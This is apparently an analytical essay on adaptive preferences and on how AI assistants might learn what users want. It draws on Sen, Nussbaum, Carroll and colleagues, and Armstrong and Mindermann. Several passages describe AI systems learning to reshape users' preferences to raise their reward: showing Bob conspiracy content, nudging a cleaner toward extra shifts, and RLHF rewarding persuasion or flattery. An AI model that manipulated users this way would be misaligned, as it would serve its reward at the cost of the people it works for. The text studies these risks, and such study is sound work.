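Sen concluded that satisfaction is the wrong measure of how well deprived people are doing. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) argues that people with little hope of change have good reason to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, since this saves them from constant disappointment. Their deprivation then hardly appears in measures of happiness or satisfied desire, even though they are still underfed or overworked. Sen proposes looking instead at their capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, being able to read, or appearing in public without shame.

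People who get used to having little can also end up with even less. Sen writes that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", and argues that family members who value their own wellbeing less tend to get less when the family divides things up. He suggests, without giving a formula, that a bargaining model by the mathematician John Nash could use people's perceived interests in place of their real ones. In Nash's model, two people choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement.

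Suppose a couple have ten hours of free time a week to divide, and would have none if they fell out. If the wife gets h hours and each cares only about their own, they maximise h × (10 − h), which gives them five hours each. Now suppose she counts an hour of his free time as worth a fraction w of an hour of her own, while he still counts only his. They then maximise

[h + w × (10 − h)] × (10 − h)

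For w up to 0.5, her share comes to 5 × (1 − 2w)/(1 − w) hours.

| How much she counts an hour of his (w) | Her free hours | His free hours | Her gain as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

She loses all her free time, but a survey of her satisfaction would show no change. The result would be the same if she gave up the time out of love. Sen accepts that people have goals besides their own wellbeing, but he argues that we shouldn't confuse achieving those goals with being well off.

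The philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended Sen's approach by saying which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that any defence of universal standards has to treat some of the things people want as more central than others. Her list has ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's surroundings, including political rights and property.

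One of her cases is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and Nussbaum reports that she later helped other battered women take their cases to the police. Unlike the fox, Vasanti never decided that what she lacked was worthless, but she had no sense that she had a right to it. Asking her about pain would therefore have revealed a problem that no one could have inferred from her decision to stay.

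Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes rest under play. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her book *Women and Human Development*, she writes that many women have a "double day" of paid work followed by housework and childcare, which leaves them little opportunity to play. Elsewhere in the book she says that people who have such opportunities may still choose to be workaholics. She wants governments to secure the capability and let each person decide whether to use it. This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well for governments, which can limit working hours. An AI assistant usually can't give anyone a free evening, and it has to decide how to interpret the fact that a person doesn't ask for one.

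### Bargains and healthy adjustments

Outsiders can easily overuse the idea of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader accepts the concept but warns against treating deprived people as poor judges in general. Adaptation tends to be selective, so a woman who thinks her sons should eat first may still be shrewd about money and clear about what she wants for her daughters. Khader also warns against mistaking a lack of options for a flaw in someone's thinking. She thinks people who want to help should work with deprived people to determine what would make their lives better, and she doesn't think a suspect preference entitles helpers to overrule them.

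Many apparently adaptive preferences may be sensible compromises. In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a religious community in Old Delhi who wear the veil. They complain that it is hot and restricts them, but they also value the standing it brings and know they would be penalized for refusing to wear it. They still want things they can't have, and have chosen the best combination available. Taking away the veil but leaving the penalties for not wearing it would make them worse off.

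Some evidence also suggests that people can think beyond their own circumstances. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark draws on a survey of how ordinary South Africans see a good life. Their answers overlapped with Sen's capabilities and with theories based on happiness and on resources. People who rate their own lives generously may therefore still give useful answers about what a good life contains.

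Some adjustments are healthy. A runner who comes to prefer walking at seventy gains nothing by longing to run marathons. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious, lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that discounting such ratings as adaptation assumes the very point in dispute, that disability makes these people's lives worse.

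Little is lost when someone adjusts to a limit that nobody can remove, such as the runner's old knees. But someone could have given the Bengal widows more food, and when people adjust to a limit that others could remove, those others have one less reason to remove it. Asking whether other people could remove the limit is probably the best rough way to separate the two kinds, though it doesn't settle what is best for one person. A single worker can't raise wages in her town, and she may well be happier if she stops minding that they are low.

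### Five hours of sleep and two jobs

Suppose a woman cleans offices from six in the morning until two, then stacks shelves from five until eleven at night. She tells her AI assistant that five hours of sleep is enough. She may mean any of several things, and the assistant couldn't tell which from her words alone.

| Why she says it | What she would do if one job paid enough | What would help now |
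|---|---|---|
| She needs unusually little sleep | Go on sleeping five hours | Planning around five hours |
| She hasn't noticed what short nights are doing to her | Perhaps sleep no longer, at least at first | Telling her what sleep researchers have found |
| It is the best bargain she can get | Sleep longer, and say so if asked | Planning around five hours, and looking for better-paid work |
| She has stopped wanting more | Say five hours is fine, then perhaps change her mind after some longer nights | Asking again when her circumstances change |

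In the third case, a system that records "prefers five hours" has mistaken a constraint for a value. Her choice shows that, with her current rent, she wants the second wage more than the extra sleep. If she gets a better job, an assistant that still fills her evenings with tasks and wakes her at five is following a preference she never had. It would do better to record the condition with the preference and ask how much she would sleep if she could drop a job.

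The question won't identify every case, because someone who has stopped wanting more sleep may give the same answer as someone who needs little. Only a few months of working one job would show the difference. In the meantime, the assistant should mostly do as she asks. Urging her to take better care of herself would treat a shortage of money as a fault in her attitude, which is the mistake Khader describes.

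A company that learned from thousands of such workers could repeat Sen's household bargain on a larger scale and do more harm than one assistant. If a supermarket chain's shift-planning software gives late shifts to whoever objects least, it will give them to people who have learned not to object, and then treat their silence as evidence that they like late shifts.

### When the system changes the person

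In these cases, someone's circumstances shaped their preferences before any AI system began to learn them. An AI system can also change preferences itself. Models of preference learning usually have one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action the system takes can change θ as well as the outside world, and so can change how the person will score its next action.

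In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first step at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further step at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total reaches zero at the second step and is positive from the third. Training it to maximize that total can therefore teach it to change Bob, even if nobody intends to manipulate him.

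The cleaner's case works the same way over two periods. Suppose she has only one job for now and wants to keep her evenings free. For the next two months, her assistant can leave her evenings alone, keep encouraging her to take extra shifts, or teach her bookkeeping so she can get a better-paid day job. If it encourages the shifts, by the second month she has come to see free evenings as laziness and wants to fill them with work. The other two plans don't change her preferences. The invented scores below rate each plan in each month relative to leaving her evenings alone.

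| Plan | By her earlier preferences | By the later, work-loving preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Encourage extra shifts | −4 − 4 = −8 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Teach bookkeeping | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Which plan is best depends on whose scores count.

| Rule | Leave alone | Extra shifts | Bookkeeping | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the preferences she starts with | 0 | −8 | 2 | Bookkeeping |
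| Use the preferences she ends up with | 0 | 20 | 2 | Extra shifts |
| Score each month by her preferences at the time | 0 | −4 + 10 = 6 | 2 | Extra shifts |
| Allow only what both sets rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Bookkeeping |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and match several of them, with some simplification, to existing methods. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time resemble the month-by-month rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the rule that uses final preferences, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Learning someone's preferences once and then optimising for them resembles the rule that uses initial preferences.

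A further problem with the month-by-month total is that it adds points she gave in one state of mind to points she gave in another, although reward scores have no natural unit. If her later preferences were just as strong but recorded on a scale a third as long, extra shifts would score −4 + 3.3, or −0.7, and the rule would select bookkeeping. The rule that consults both sets of preferences avoids this because it never adds their points together.

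A shorter planning period can remove some of the incentive. An assistant that planned only one month ahead would count just the −4 and not encourage the extra shifts. The danger grows with longer periods. Even if the later preferences gave extra shifts only one point a month, encouraging them would score higher than leaving her alone over any period of six months or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with one permanent change. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than they ever could without it, then over a long enough period the best-scoring plan is to change them, however low the scores are at first. But planning only a short way ahead doesn't prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait gets clicks at once and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even where a far-sighted one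 might not.

### Why the first preferences are not always the right ones

Using the preferences people start with would have protected Bob, but it can fail people whose preferences hardship has already shaped. Suppose the cleaner first uses the assistant after a year of double shifts, when she already thinks free evenings are for lazy people. Her initial preferences are now the work-loving ones, so the rule selects extra shifts, with a score of 20. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If she later began to want her evenings back, the system would still score that change by her old preferences and might work against it.

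The rule can even lead people to abandon the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about a man called Derek who longs to be a poet but doesn't pursue it. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he becomes a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original preferences.

Requiring a plan to be acceptable under both sets of preferences works better in these examples, but it often rules out everything except inaction, as it does for Bob. The rule also treats inaction as neutral, which it isn't for a woman on double shifts. A plan to help her cut back might satisfy the preferences she had a year ago but conflict with the ones she has now, so the rule would forbid it and her hours would stay the same. The model also counts only states of mind that the person could still reach.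 If nothing the assistant did could revive her wish for free evenings, her old preferences would no longer count, and the rule would allow extra shifts. It therefore gives the least protection to the people hardship has changed most. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that including states of mind people can't reach would require further moral judgements.

Those judgements are hard to avoid, because Vasanti's story has much the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Both came to reject an outlook they once held and would now defend the change. We approve of Vasanti's change and not Bob's because she learned something true about her rights and gained a way out, while he came to believe things that are false. The scores don't include these differences. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same numbers as their own example can make the influence look welcome.

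### Limits on how far a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is an attempt to express some of these judgements mathematically. It would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing only within five constraints on how it changes that person. The system should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, stay within a budget for total influence, and not worsen factual errors that shape their preferences. The person should endorse the result at the end. When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

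The first constraint applies well to the cleaner. Kanwal and Tran give the example of somebody who works to support their family until the work undermines family life. An assistant could point this out to her without any theory of how much she ought to sleep. Under the constraint on factual errors, it could also tell her that people who sleep too little often don't notice how much their attention suffers. Asking for her endorsement at the end is a much weaker check, since an assistant that had talked her into loving extra shifts would easily get it.

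Much depends on the influence budget, which limits how far the system's plan can shift a person's preferences. The system predicts what those preferences would be at each step, on average, under its plan and under some baseline, and measures the distance between the two. The distance at each step must stay below one limit, and the total across all steps must stay below another. Suppose the person's preferences are a single number, the free hours she wants each week. Without the system she would keep wanting ten, but with it she would want nine, then eight, then seven. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, which total 6, so a limit of 5 on the total would rule out the plan.

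However, the sum counts a lasting change of mind more heavily than a passing craze, even though a good teacher hopes for lasting change. If a person changes once, by one hour, and stays changed, the distance is 1 at every step and uses up the same budget after five steps. The formula also compares averages, so it would show no influence from a system equally likely to push someone three hours up or three hours down.

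Teaching is the hardest case for any limit of this kind. People go to school, therapy and piano lessons partly so that they will want different things afterwards. In the two-month example, the rule that consulted both sets of preferences allowed bookkeeping because the studying subtracted only one point. If it had subtracted four, the course would have scored −1 by her earlier preferences and the rule would have forbidden it, even if she would have been glad of it for the rest of her life. Kanwal and Tran propose changing the baseline, so that an AI tutor is compared with a human tutor and not with the absence of teaching. This is a good answer where there is an accepted human practice to copy, but it helps less with a companion chatbot, where people could reasonably propose a friend, a therapist or an evening alone as the comparison.

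They also admit that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it fails when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Helping that person may require a large change in those preferences. But a developer who is allowed to decide which preferences hardship has damaged, and to repair them, has a great deal of power over people who are badly placed to object. Trying to work out what these people would want if they were better informed makes the decision less arbitrary, but someone still has to make that judgment.

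Asking people whether they want to change is a more modest safeguard. Someone who signs up for a bookkeeping course has agreed to the boredom and probably to having different ambitions afterward, whereas the cleaner never agreed to a campaign for extra shifts. Asking for consent wouldn't help people who, like Vasanti, don't yet know they could want something else, but an assistant can tell them what the law says and let them decide for themselves.

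People can also ask for the kind of adjustment that worried Sen. After a bad week, the cleaner might ask her assistant to help her stop minding that she has no evenings. Elster would see this as closer to the Stoic than to the fox, because she has chosen it. She has a right to ask, and the assistant should help, but it should also check whether she has an alternative. If her employer owes her overtime, or a day job nearby pays better, she would want to know that before she tries to stop minding.

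## Working out what people would want if they made no mistakes

An assistant that tells the cleaner about her unpaid overtime gives her a missing fact and leaves the decision to her. A more ambitious assistant would work out what she would want if she had all the relevant facts and reasoned perfectly, and then act on that. Her preferences, with the mistakes removed, would still be the standard. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all proposed versions of this idea, and every version needs a way to tell a mistake from a preference.

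### The ideal adviser

Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* that moral judgements can be true or false, but that no one kind of life is likely to suit everybody. On his account, something is good for you if a version of you with full information and perfect rationality would want you, as you actually are, to desire it (Zhuang, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*). In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

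The words "as you actually are" matter because a version of you who already knew how your report would turn out might be too bored to finish it but still want you to.

The adviser also has to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could know all this at once. For example, part of growing up in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives, and an adviser who remembers the alternatives can't experience that ignorance. The adviser could forget each life before trying the next, but would then have trouble comparing them. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a perfect mind might see an ordinary mind as most of us see severe brain damage, and might think the person would be better off dead.

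Connie Rosati added in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that so much information would change the adviser's character. You might not like or trust the changed adviser, and it isn't clear why their opinion should settle what is good for you just because they started out as you.

These objections are strong against an adviser who knows everything, but the person with a report due on Friday doesn't need such an adviser. If they knew how long the report would take and how they would feel in the morning, they would still be recognisably the same person. Fumagalli's informed preferences require little more than this kind of knowledge. But an idealisation this modest will miss some mistakes, and somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant.

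### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a related idea as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known.

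Yudkowsky extends this from one fact to everything people might learn, and from Fred to everyone. He proposes that the AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where those improved wishes largely agree. He recognizes that predictions of these wishes could be wrong and suggests three measures of how far to trust them.

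*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person now. Someone working at 1 a.m. who learned that the deadline had moved to Monday would accept at once that they would rather be in bed, so the distance is short. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would resent a reminder tonight but tomorrow would resent not having been given one. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

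Yudkowsky also thought that our distant, wiser selves should find it easier to veto something than to order it. If they would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it's a weak reason to fill everyone's life with them. He set a stricter rule between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He didn't extend this rule to an AI powerful enough to grant a wish that gets people killed, but an assistant at 1 a.m. is much more like a friend than like that AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, reserves the proposal for a very advanced AI that its developers are extremely confident they can align with complicated goals.

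### Removing the bias from people's choices

Economists need corrected preferences for more ordinary purposes, such as deciding whether a policy makes people better off. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes two experiments that illustrate why preferences are hard to correct. In one, students choosing between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while those who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. In the other, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, regardless of when the snack would arrive. It seems irrational for ownership or the time of choosing to affect these choices, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 was too low or $7.12 too high.

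Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, a method Hausman calls preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They mean the judgement people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

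Some economists try to recover that judgement by discarding choices people made while distracted or confused. Others write down a formula for a bias, estimate its size from a person's choices and set it to zero. For example, a doctor might use this method to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats everyone as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They accept that some mistakes are obvious, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But they see no psychological evidence for an inner chooser with consistent preferences about everything.

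They imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not settle which is better for him, and he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front. Acting on that feeling breaks no rule of reasoning. If so, SuperReasoner's choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does, and removing Joe's errors wouldn't reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

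### The defenders' replies

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner chooser. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These are ordinary facts about Joe, and they suggest that he would choose fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answered by describing Joe more fully. Joe also values small pleasures, and thinks people can be too strict about keeping their resolutions. He chooses the cake in the cafeteria, then regrets it in front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry and is thinking about his waistline. But if he had been short of money and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on his mood.

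The critics are right that we can't tell from inconsistency alone which choice was the mistake. But Hausman's kind of evidence can be fairly strong. For example, many of the students in Avery and colleagues' study regretted their late nights. If one of them never regretted an early night, that would be a good reason to think staying up late was the mistake.

Defenders of corrected preferences can also avoid assuming an inner chooser by defining these preferences as the ones a more consistent version of the person would have, with as little changed as possible. Suppose someone wants to be alert at nine, believes that this requires going to bed now, and intends to stay up. Going to bed would make them consistent, but so would giving up on being alert, and neither change is obviously smaller. A defender can choose between them by appealing to the platitude that sleep is good for people. That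 is reasonable, but it adds a standard other than the person's preferences.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the economists' methods. Researchers who map unemployment may have to assign everyone a single home address, including people with two homes or none, but they don't claim to have discovered where those people truly live. A doctor could similarly make a patient's answers consistent without claiming to have discovered what the patient truly wants. An assistant could do this too, if its developers treated the result as a working assumption that the user can correct.

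### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

AI researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they look for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. To do this, they have to assume something about how people get from goals to choices.

Researchers often assume that people choose noisily, so that the probability of an option is proportional to exp(value). With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. If someone stays up late on 25 nights out of 30, the odds are 5 to 1, and the formula puts the value of staying up ln(5), or about 1.6, above the value of going to bed. Random slips matter less with more nights of data. But people also make systematic mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If this person keeps staying up later than is good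 for them, more data will only make the researchers more confident of the wrong goal.

Researchers can instead build a particular bias into the model. Suppose staying up gives someone 5 units of enjoyment tonight and 8 units of discomfort tomorrow. Because of present bias, they give anything later than today half its weight. At night they compare 5 with 0.5 × 8 = 4 and stay up. A day earlier, the enjoyment and the discomfort are both in the future, so both get half weight. They compare 2.5 with 4 and plan to sleep.

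Researchers who assumed that the late-night choice was rational would conclude that the harm from staying up was below 5. If they included the bias in their model, they could recover the true harm of 8 and conclude that the person is 3 units worse off for staying up. This is consistent with the students' choice of earlier bedtimes when asked earlier in the day.

Another explanation fits the same choices equally well. In this one, the harm from staying up is really only 4, and the person judges correctly at night. They make their mistake a day earlier, when they can't vividly imagine how pleasant a quiet evening will be and so give it half its true value.

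| | Present bias | Underrating the evening in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment tonight | 5 | 5 |
| True cost tomorrow | 8 | 4 |
| Comparison a day earlier | 2.5 against 4: plans to sleep | 2.5 against 4: plans to sleep |
| Comparison at night | 5 against 4: stays up | 5 against 4: stays up |
| What is better for them | Sleeping, by 3 | Staying up, by 1 |

The person compares the same numbers in both stories, so even random slips would be just as frequent. But the assistant should help them go to bed in one story and leave them alone in the other. Joe at the mirror and Joe in the cafeteria disagree in much the same way.

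### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

Researchers could look for other choices that would separate these two stories. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of behaviour can solve the general problem. They call the process that turns goals into behaviour a planner, p. If R is the person's reward function and π is everything they would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π

The paper generously assumes that an observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly. Even then, π is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the person's goals and produces π.

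Suppose an assistant has seen someone awake at 2 a.m. most nights, and the person says they want more sleep. They may be tired and biased, or they may be content and just being polite. There are also less obvious explanations.

| What they want | How they choose | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep | They give too little weight to tomorrow | Help with going to bed |
| Late nights, and not to seem odd | They do what they enjoy and say what people expect | Leaving them alone |
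| Exactly what they do, including saying they want more sleep | Perfectly | Keeping everything as it is |
| The opposite of everything they do | They always pick the worst option | Reversing all their choices |
| Nothing | They would act this way whatever their goals were | Nothing |

The last three explanations are absurd, but they fit the evidence perfectly. Scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that the absurd ones are simpler by this measure.

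Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that lists what they do. The absurd explanations add almost nothing to that list. For example, one might add only a line that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A sensible explanation has to include far more about the person's biases. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need many details like that.

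Every sensible explanation also has a reversed twin. Define −p as the planner that treats any goal as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who wants sleep but makes mistakes in pursuing it behaves exactly like someone who hates sleep, chooses as if each of their goals were its opposite, and makes the same mistakes. Written as a program, the second description is longer by only a couple of minus signs, so we can't reliably choose between the two by picking the simpler one.

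Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the results about the absurd and reversed explanations hold for any reasonable programming language, but their claim that sensible explanations are longer is a plausible conjecture.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful in practice. The choice between theories of what a person wants matters a great deal, because an assistant would do opposite things for two people who behave identically but want opposite things. Without assumptions about how people choose, the evidence always fits some goal for which the assistant's loss is at least half the largest possible, whatever strategy it follows.

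### The assumptions that settle the 2 a.m. case

Most people would still make a reasonable guess about the person at 2 a.m., and their guesses would often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People can't learn these beliefs by observation, because they need them to interpret what they observe.

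Several assumptions could settle this case. The person is probably tired if people usually mean what they say about themselves, but probably content if people usually like what they do night after night. A developer might assume instead that a judgement made when rested counts for more than one made at 2 a.m., which again suggests that the person is tired.

Another plausible assumption, that people will go to some trouble for things they want, makes further evidence useful. Someone who raises the subject of sleep unprompted, sets quiet hours and gets annoyed with themselves for ignoring them probably does want more sleep. Someone who mentions it only when a colleague says they look exhausted, and shows no interest in remedies, may well be making conversation. Without the assumption, the quiet hours are just another behavior that the absurd explanations also account for.

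The developers supply most of these assumptions when they choose a model of how people decide. If their model includes present bias but not the tendency to underrate evenings in advance, the assistant will tend to conclude that people should go to bed. Its users may never learn that the developers made this choice. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

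A user could supply the assumption instead. An assistant could ask which wish it should follow when the plan someone made at lunch conflicts with what they want at midnight. The answer might depend on when it asks, so it should ask at both times. If both answers favour the lunchtime plan, the assistant has good grounds to remind them of it. If the answers differ, the conflict is real, and cleverer inference probably won't resolve it. People's right to run their own lives is then a reason to let them decide each night, whether or not a perfectly rational version of them would want that.

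Armstrong and Mindermann hope the method can work if researchers make a few minimal assumptions and infer the rest from data.

### How far ahead users must plan

Users can also try to correct a system by changing how they behave. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how hard this is when a system tries to keep people engaged. In Shirali's model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with something, and an impulsive part decides for how long.

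One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Once the singer comes on, they listen longer, which gives the system an incentive to keep playing her. They can signal what they want by refusing to listen, but then they get no music for a while. Many other users may want the singer and have taught the system to recommend her by default.

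Suppose calm music is worth b to this user each time and the singer is worth a smaller amount, a. Refusing the singer costs a now and gains b − a each time afterwards. When the other users' influence is strong enough, refusing is worthwhile only if the number of interactions the user takes into account is greater than

b / (b − a)

If calm music is worth 5 and the singer 4, the user has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 4.5, the user has to look more than ten ahead. People who look less far ahead go along with whatever the system favors. Users therefore have to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, though they also lose least each time they give in.

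Shirali also finds that a small signal that takes slight effort helps, such as an extra click to show disinterest. It lets users show what they want without giving up so much of what is on offer. In the example with values of 5 and 4, suppose the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of clicking subtracts 0.5 from the user's value. The user then needs to look only about 3.5 interactions ahead.

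This is a mathematical result, and Shirali didn't test it on real users. The model also assumes that people know what they want and that the deliberate part of the mind is right about it. Infante and colleagues would dispute that, since they doubt that deliberation alone can always produce consistent preferences. Still, a "not tonight" button would be easy to build, and it would let people say what they want without first having to act with more self-control.

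### When a system with different preferences helps

An assistant can sometimes help a person without sharing their preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies people who know roughly what they want but sometimes pick the wrong option. An algorithm narrows the options, and the person chooses from the rest. In one example, Alice has three possible routes. On her own, she takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. When a map app offers her only the best and the worst, she always chooses the best. The app ranks the two lower routes differently from Alice, but she benefits because it removes the one she confuses with her favourite.

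The same can happen with bedtimes. Suppose going to bed at 11:30 is worth 2 to someone, 12:30 is worth 1.5, and 3 a.m. is worth −1, and they choose each with probability proportional to exp(value). A second person has the same values but chooses much more noisily, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/5). The table shows the average value each person gets.

| Options offered | Fairly accurate chooser | Very noisy chooser |
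|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.73 | 1.14 |
| 11:30 and 12:30 | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| 11:30 and 3 a.m. | 1.86 | 0.94 |

The menu of 11:30 or 3 a.m. is the best one for someone who is fairly good at choosing, because they will rarely pick 3 a.m. For a very noisy chooser, it is worse than no help. Song and colleagues prove more generally that disagreement about a person's least valuable options helps them, while ranking their favourite too low always hurts them. For very noisy choosers, disagreement about anything of real value tends to be harmful.

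An assistant therefore has to be right about what the person likes best, and the tired and polite readings of the 2 a.m. case differ on this. It should also offer shorter menus only to people who want them, since someone who asks for a 12:30 bedtime may have a good reason.

One menu can't suit every user. If 99% of people want to sleep at night and 1% work night shifts, the menu with the greatest total benefit may offer only night-time hours, leaving the shift workers worse off than with no assistant. Song and colleagues show that adding a little randomness to the menu can sometimes make everyone better off than with no assistant. If a daytime option appears occasionally, a night nurse will usually take it and most other people will ignore it. An assistant that can ask her when she works would do better still.

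## Training assistants on how people fare later

Several recent proposals would change preference learning so that an assistant's training depends less on whether people liked a conversation and more on what happened afterwards. For example, developers could ask a night nurse a month after an assistant advised her whether the advice had helped, and train the assistant on her answer. They then wouldn't have to work out what she would ideally want.

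### A mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues think companies should offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing. People would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would stay as it is for summaries, code and similar work. The new mode would succeed if, days or weeks later, users had fewer regrets or had made progress towards their goals, for example.

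Users would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. At 1 a.m., a concierge would write the next paragraph of the user's report. A collaborator might ask which parts have to be ready by Friday, and a coach might mention that the user said last week they wanted to sleep more. The assistant would have to tie any objection to the user's stated goals or to evidence, and the user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

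Anderson and colleagues compare this mode to a mentor or therapist who says unwelcome things. They also compare it to a parent who refuses a child sweets, but this comparison is worse because parents have an authority over children that nobody has over an adult's bedtime. Choosing the role makes the difference, since someone who picks a coach has invited the reminders, whereas Claude's users had not invited it to tell them to go to bed.

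People's needs can also change during a conversation. In some reported cases, users told a chatbot that they were distressed or losing sleep, and it carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator. Anderson and colleagues would have the chatbot watch for such patterns, mention them, and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role.

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the broader proposal of building support for human flourishing into every stage of development, from choosing training text to testing after release. Users and communities would decide what flourishing means for them, and could choose between packages of values from competing suppliers. The paper distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that somebody else imposes on them, but it leaves open when, if ever, an assistant may resist a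 user's request for the sake of the user's long-term good.

### Why later results are hard to learn from

A rater can compare two answers in a minute, but a survey a month later produces one score for everything the assistant said in that time, about 600 replies for someone who sends 20 messages a day. The score also depends on the person's health, their manager and the weather. It is hard to work out which actions led to a delayed result, and researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

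Small effects add to the difficulty because detecting them takes many users. Suppose one version of an assistant leaves people 0.05 standard deviations better off after a month than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, developers would need answers from about 6,300 users of each version. For a difference of 0.10, the size of the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks, they would need about 1,600. A large company could compare two finished models this way, but not every adjustment it makes during training. It might also have replaced both models before the answers arrived.

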